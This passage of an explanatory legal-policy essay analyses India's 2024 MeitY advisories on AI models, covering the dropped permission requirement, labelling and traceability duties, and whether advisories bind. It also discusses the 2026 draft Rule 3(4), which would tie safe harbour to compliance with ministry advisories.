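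The founders cannot tell whether they need permission. Their company may be a "platform", but the term is undefined. The company has finished its own tests, so the model may no longer be "under-testing", unless the ministry would expect a test of 10,000 questions. A 4% error rate may or may not make the model "unreliable". If the founders decide to apply anyway, there is no form and no office to send it to. They could write to the official who signed the letter, but they would not know what evidence to enclose or how long to wait for a reply.

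The letter is also unclear about labelling individual answers. It covers text that could serve as misinformation, which might include wrong advice about a pesticide. But if a farmer copies an answer into a WhatsApp message, the copy will probably lose any metadata attached to the original.

The minister's posts of 4 March are the most practical help, because six people with a new website are a startup in any ordinary sense. A sensible lawyer would probably tell them to launch with a clear warning, keep the test results, correct errors quickly and save a copy of the posts. The lawyer would find it harder to give that advice to a company with 300 employees and four million users.

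### Permission or a label

Labelling a model burdens a company much less than seeking permission to release it. Tripathy thought a minimal disclaimer would satisfy the revised advisory's labelling requirement for unreliable models and would be unlikely to cause companies difficulty. A company can also release a labelled product and fix it afterwards. But people quickly learn to ignore warnings that appear on everything, and a label does not help someone whom a chatbot defames.

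Requiring permission can stop harm before it happens. This matters most when the harm would be severe or irreversible and an examiner knows what to look for. The advisory's permission requirement met neither condition, because it covered spelling tools as well as dangerous systems and the examiner would have had no standard to apply.

Requiring government permission before release would also have given the decision to officials with a conflict of interest. An official reviewing Gemini could not have tried every question, but might well have tried some about the prime minister, whose government employed the official and faced an election within weeks. Even an honest reviewer would have been under pressure to treat unflattering answers as unreliable, and companies would have had a reason to make their chatbots avoid questions about him.

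For ordinary chatbots, release with a label was the better choice, provided that companies remained liable for the harm they caused and corrected faults quickly. For more dangerous systems, there was already a middle option between labelling and requiring permission. Tripathy pointed to the United States executive order of October 2023, which required AI developers to give the government their safety test results but not to obtain a licence. She wrote that if MeitY wanted a permission regime, it would have to specify the parameters, the standards and the approval process.

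## The 15 March revision and whether an advisory is binding

MeitY's revised advisory of 15 March 2024 dropped the permission requirement and the status report but kept most of the other instructions, with some rewording. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported that the obligations were the same but "the language has been toned down". This description understates the importance of dropping the permission requirement and leaves out the places where the new text went further than the old one.

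### The two texts compared

Two law firms listed the differences between the advisories, in Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *MEITY advisory* and Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries*. The main points are these:

| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished or unreliable models | Government permission and a label | A label only |
| Popup warning users of errors | Optional | Optional, "or equivalent" |
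| Unlawful content | Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act | The same, plus other laws |
| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to elections | Unchanged |
| Terms of service | Warn users about dealing in unlawful content | Nearly unchanged |
| Possible deepfakes and misinformation | Label or identifier, with wording about the user and first originator | Label or identifier, with wording about anyone who makes changes |
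| Penalties | Possible prosecution under existing law | Nearly unchanged |
| Deadline | Immediate, with a report in 15 days | Immediate, with no report |

The disputed clause on unfinished models changed most. In the new version, quoted in The Indian Express' *Centre scraps requirement to seek its nod before launching ‘untested’ AI*, the ministry told companies to label the output of such models as possibly unreliable before offering the models to users in India. It also changed "under-testing" to "under-tested", which describes a model that has not been tested enough. A developer could therefore no longer avoid the clause just by announcing that testing was over.

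The clause also gained the phrase "further development on such models". This seems to cover a startup that fine-tunes another company's model, a case the March 1 text did not mention. The wider wording added little burden for such a startup because it now needed only a label.

Companies could give the warning through a consent popup or an equivalent. IPRMENTLAW, a legal website, asked whether the existing line on ChatGPT's page about errors would qualify. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) pointed out that a consent popup normally asks for agreement, whereas the ministry wanted only to inform people.

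The revised advisory added "other laws in force" to its category of unlawful content. Several law firms thought this expanded the category, but it did so less than it appears, because the March 1 advisory already invoked Rule 3(1)(b), whose last item covers content that "violates any law for the time being in force".

The new letter did not settle who had to comply. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) noted that the letter left out all of the ministers' clarifications and again addressed every intermediary and platform. Startups no longer needed an exemption from the permission requirement, but they had no written exemption from the labelling or bias clauses. Tripathy advised all intermediaries to follow the letter until the ministry formally said otherwise.

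She also expected it to affect developers who are not intermediaries. A platform that uses another firm's model would pass the risk on by contract, asking the developer for warranties, audits and a promise to cover losses. A small developer could therefore face much of the burden even if the ministry never wrote to it.

### The eight platforms

Mondaq's *AI In The Spotlight* (2024), a law-firm article, is wrong on the most important point of the revision. It states that the ministry kept the permission requirement for eight large platforms. The Indian Express reported that the ministry had "dropped altogether" the need to seek its permission. AZB & Partners, JSA, Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan and Tripathy agree, and none of them mentions an exception for large companies.

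The mistake probably came from combining two facts. Chandrasekhar had said on 4 March that only large platforms needed permission, and the ministry sent the revised advisory to eight of them. Business Today lists the recipients as Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft/LinkedIn and ShareChat. A reader could easily mistake these recipients for the companies that still needed permission.

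Business Today also reported that the same eight had received the December 2023 and March 1 advisories. datenschutz notizen's *A tale of two advisories* confirms this for the March 1 advisory. The list names Google "for Gemini" and Microsoft "for OpenAI", so the ministry seems to have reached the maker of ChatGPT through its investor. All eight entries are social media or messaging services or their owners, although the advisory was about AI models.

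### Whether users must be traceable

Accounts also differ on whether a company must be able to identify the person who made a fake. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* lists three things the label or metadata must reveal, including the user and the "creator or first originator". JSA likewise says the ministry kept the duty to identify the originator and added one to identify anyone who changes the content. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan mention the first originator in their discussion of the revised advisory, but their comparison table mentions only people who make changes.

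In the 15 March revision, the ministry most likely dropped the reference to the originator and kept a narrower form of tracing. The best evidence is the advisory's wording, quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Removes Permit Requirement For Untested AI Models; Calls For Labelling Content*. The label has to show that someone made or altered the content with the intermediary's "computer resource". If a user then makes changes, the metadata should make it possible to identify "such user or computer resource". The quoted passage does not mention a creator or first originator. IPRMENTLAW's summary matches this passage, while Lexplosion's list closely follows the March 1 text.

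The narrower form has a strange result. If one person uses an app to generate a fake video of a candidate and a second person adds subtitles, the label must identify the app and the metadata must identify the second person, or at least that person's computer. On a literal reading, nothing has to identify the first person. However, a company might argue that generating a video from a photograph is itself a "change", which would make the first person traceable too.

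Either duty would be hard to carry out. An app can record edits people make inside it, but it cannot control what they do in other software. AZB & Partners added that people can easily remove watermarks and that the ministry had not said which techniques it would accept. Tripathy expected tagging to be slow and expensive, and questioned whether the metadata might be personal data.

### Why the ministry changed its mind

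No official explanation for the reversal is known. Most commentators credit the protests. The Indian Express wrote that the ministry acted after "intense backlash", and Saraf and Partners that the backlash "did force" the change. AZB & Partners were more cautious, writing that the change was "presumably due to industry concerns". The evidence is mainly that founders and investors had complained above all about the permission requirement, and the ministry dropped it within two weeks. IAMAI's part, if any, is unknown.

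JSA attributed the revision to ambiguities in the first text. That text was ambiguous, but clarity was probably not the ministry's main aim, because the revision still did not define "platform", "unreliable" or "bias". Removing the permission clause made the remaining ambiguity much less of a problem, since a company unsure whether its model was unreliable could now just add a warning.

The ministry may also have dropped the permission requirement because the advisory had already achieved its purpose. The Indian Express wrote that the advisory "did have an effect", because a few days later Google restricted Gemini's answers to election questions. If the ministry's real concern was what Gemini would tell voters, it then had less need for the requirement. But Google introduced similar limits in other countries, so it may have planned to restrict Gemini in India regardless of the advisory.

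The ministry may also have worried that it would lose in court. Tripathy considered the permission requirement arguably an overreach, since the IT Act gave the ministry no power to license AI. Such a worry would better explain why the ministry dropped the permission requirement than why it kept the bias clause, which also went beyond the Act. There is no direct evidence that legal advice prompted the change.

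Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, read the episode more generously, as a sign of the government's "nimbleness and agility". That phrase describes how quickly the government moved and fits any of these causes. The protests are the most convincing explanation, though a ministry that doubted its legal powers would also have had less reason to resist them.

### Whether MeitY had the power

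Critics disputed whether MeitY could have required permission. Sinha pointed out that the March 1 advisory cited no law that let the ministry demand prior approval. He argued that an official notification can have legal force, but an advisory only explains existing duties. Other critics, including Apar Gupta, Pranesh Prakash and Prasanth Sugathan, objected that the ministry had cited no power or that the letter read like an order.

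The wording supports both complaints. Chatterjee, who signed the letter, wrote that companies were "hereby advised", but also that they "must" have permission.

Sinha compared the advisory to the draft National Encryption Policy of 2015, which the government withdrew within a month, blaming a junior officer for its poor drafting. Writing on 6 March, Sinha found the government's attitude this time "bullish rather than contrite". Nine days later the ministry replaced the advisory, which made the two episodes more alike. However, the encryption policy was only a draft, whereas the ministry had asked for immediate compliance with the advisory.

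The IT Rules mention advisories in one place, Rule 13, which JSA noted lets MeitY issue guidance and advisories to publishers. But the ministry addressed its letter to intermediaries and platforms, and described it as a matter of intermediaries' due diligence. Tripathy pointed to Section 87 of the IT Act, the source of the IT Rules, which allows the central government to issue guidelines to intermediaries. MeitY did not cite that section in either letter, and a power to issue guidelines is a weak basis for a licensing system.

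The government's defenders can reply that an advisory needs no special power if it only reminds companies of their existing legal duties. That is true of the instructions on unlawful content and terms of service, which closely follow Rule 3(1)(b) and (c), but not of the permission requirement, which had no counterpart in the Rules. It is doubtful for bias, which AZB & Partners could not find specifically listed as unlawful in the Rules or the Act. It is also doubtful for metadata, because the Rules required only significant social media intermediaries to identify a first originator, as Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan noted, and the advisory extended something similar to everyone.

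The revised advisory is therefore easier to defend than the first. AZB & Partners still considered it non-binding, because it made recommendations and the ministry had not issued it under an applicable provision of the Act. Officials also called it guidance, according to IPRMENTLAW. Saraf and Partners agreed that it might not be enforceable in itself, but thought its language and officials' comments showed that the government expected companies to comply.

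### How a non-binding letter can endanger safe harbour

Tripathy took a position between these two. She wrote that the revised advisory may not be binding by itself, but a company that ignores it could also breach its binding due diligence duties under the IT Rules, which the authorities could then enforce.

Suppose the owner of an app for making and sharing realistic videos ignores the advice to label them. A user makes a fake video of a shopkeeper watering down milk, and the shopkeeper sues the app's owner for defamation. The owner claims safe harbour. The shopkeeper's lawyer produces the advisory and argues that the ministry had warned of this very risk and suggested a remedy.

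The judge would apply the reasonable-efforts test in Rule 3(1)(b), using the advisory as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The owner could answer that it had taken other precautions, such as removing the video promptly. Even if the owner lost safe harbour, the shopkeeper would still have to prove defamation.

The argument is much weaker for the permission requirement. Rule 3(1)(b) concerns what users post, and permission from an official would not stop them from posting anything, so a court would have little reason to treat a company's failure to get permission as a lack of reasonable effort. The argument would also be weaker against a company that never received the letter, especially while the ministry had not published it.

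Tripathy's view is the most persuasive of the three because it explains, without treating the advisories as law, why companies took them seriously. Mondaq's *From Safe Harbour to Command-and-Control* likewise notes that platforms followed advisories to manage risk, and that no provision explicitly made compliance a condition of safe harbour.

### Draft Rule 3(4)

In March 2026 MeitY proposed such a provision. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) describes a new Rule 3(4) of the IT Rules, which would require intermediaries to comply with the ministry's clarifications, advisories, directions, standard operating procedures, codes of practice and guidelines as part of their due diligence under Section 79. A company could then lose safe harbour solely for ignoring an advisory, without anyone having to persuade a court that following it was part of a reasonable effort.

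ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* reported that platforms had until then been able to contest advisories or delay acting on them "without consequence". That is a slight overstatement if Tripathy is right, but any consequence was uncertain and depended on a later dispute. Under the draft, companies would at least have known their legal position, and the ministry could have responded to each new kind of fake without amending the Rules.

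The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the instruments "are not anchored to the rule-making powers" of the IT Act, according to ThePrint. The Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre in Delhi, argued that the draft exceeded the power Parliament had delegated under Section 87 and avoided Parliament's scrutiny. The government must lay new rules before Parliament. An advisory skips that step, but under Rule 3(4) it would have much the same effect as a rule.

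The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human rights groups, based its objection on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, which it cites in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines*. In that case, the Supreme Court held that intermediaries need to act on content only after a court order or a notification from the appropriate government or its agencies. Both can be challenged, but the coalition argued that the draft would extend the duty to remove content to informal instruments with no legal authority of their own.

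IAMAI also objected to the draft in a May 2026 submission, as did another industry body, the Broadband India Forum. The ministry had originally asked for comments by 14 April and promised not to disclose them to anyone "at any stage" (MeitY, 2026). Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank about their regulator, but it means the public learns of an industry body's arguments only if someone other than the ministry releases them.

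### The March 1 advisory under the draft rule

If Rule 3(4) had been in force in March 2024, a large platform that launched an unreliable model without permission would have failed in its due diligence, even if the model had harmed nobody. The minister's startup exemption might not have helped smaller companies, because the draft rule covers clarifications issued by the ministry, and a post on a minister's personal X account may not be one.

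The draft rule would have given the ministry the most power over companies that host other people's content, whether or not their AI models were the most troublesome. Google depends on safe harbour for the videos that people upload to YouTube, and a dispute about Gemini might have put that protection at risk. A company that offered only a chatbot would have had less to lose, since it may have no safe harbour for the chatbot's answers anyway.

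A company could still have challenged the permission requirement in court. The government makes the IT Rules under the IT Act, so it cannot use them to give itself powers that the Act does not grant. If the Act does not allow the ministry to license AI models, a rule that makes advisories binding should not allow it either. But the company would have had to sue while its safe harbour was in doubt, and many companies would have preferred to apply for permission or delay their launch.

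### Developments since August 2026

Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported on 22 August, citing a government official, that the ministry might notify the rule before the rest of the draft amendments. No notification is known as of early December 2026, so the rule appears to remain a draft.

By November the government was discussing a larger change. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported proposals that could make platforms liable for content their algorithms promote and let users get deepfakes removed faster. The digital rights group SFLC.in (2026), citing the Indian Express, said the talks also covered closer oversight of social media and some form of advance notice about products. Advance notice would be milder than the 2024 permission requirement, because a company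 could proceed without waiting for an answer. Weakening safe harbour would also weaken Rule 3(4), because the rule relies on the threat of losing that protection.

Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that MeitY had issued another advisory, calling on platforms to share government takedown notices with the affected users, including the action taken and the alleged violation. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A of the IT Act. It would help users who want to contest a removal, and they would be more likely to get the notices if Rule 3(4) were in force. But the rule would also bind platforms to any future advisory as badly drafted as the one of 1 March 2024.
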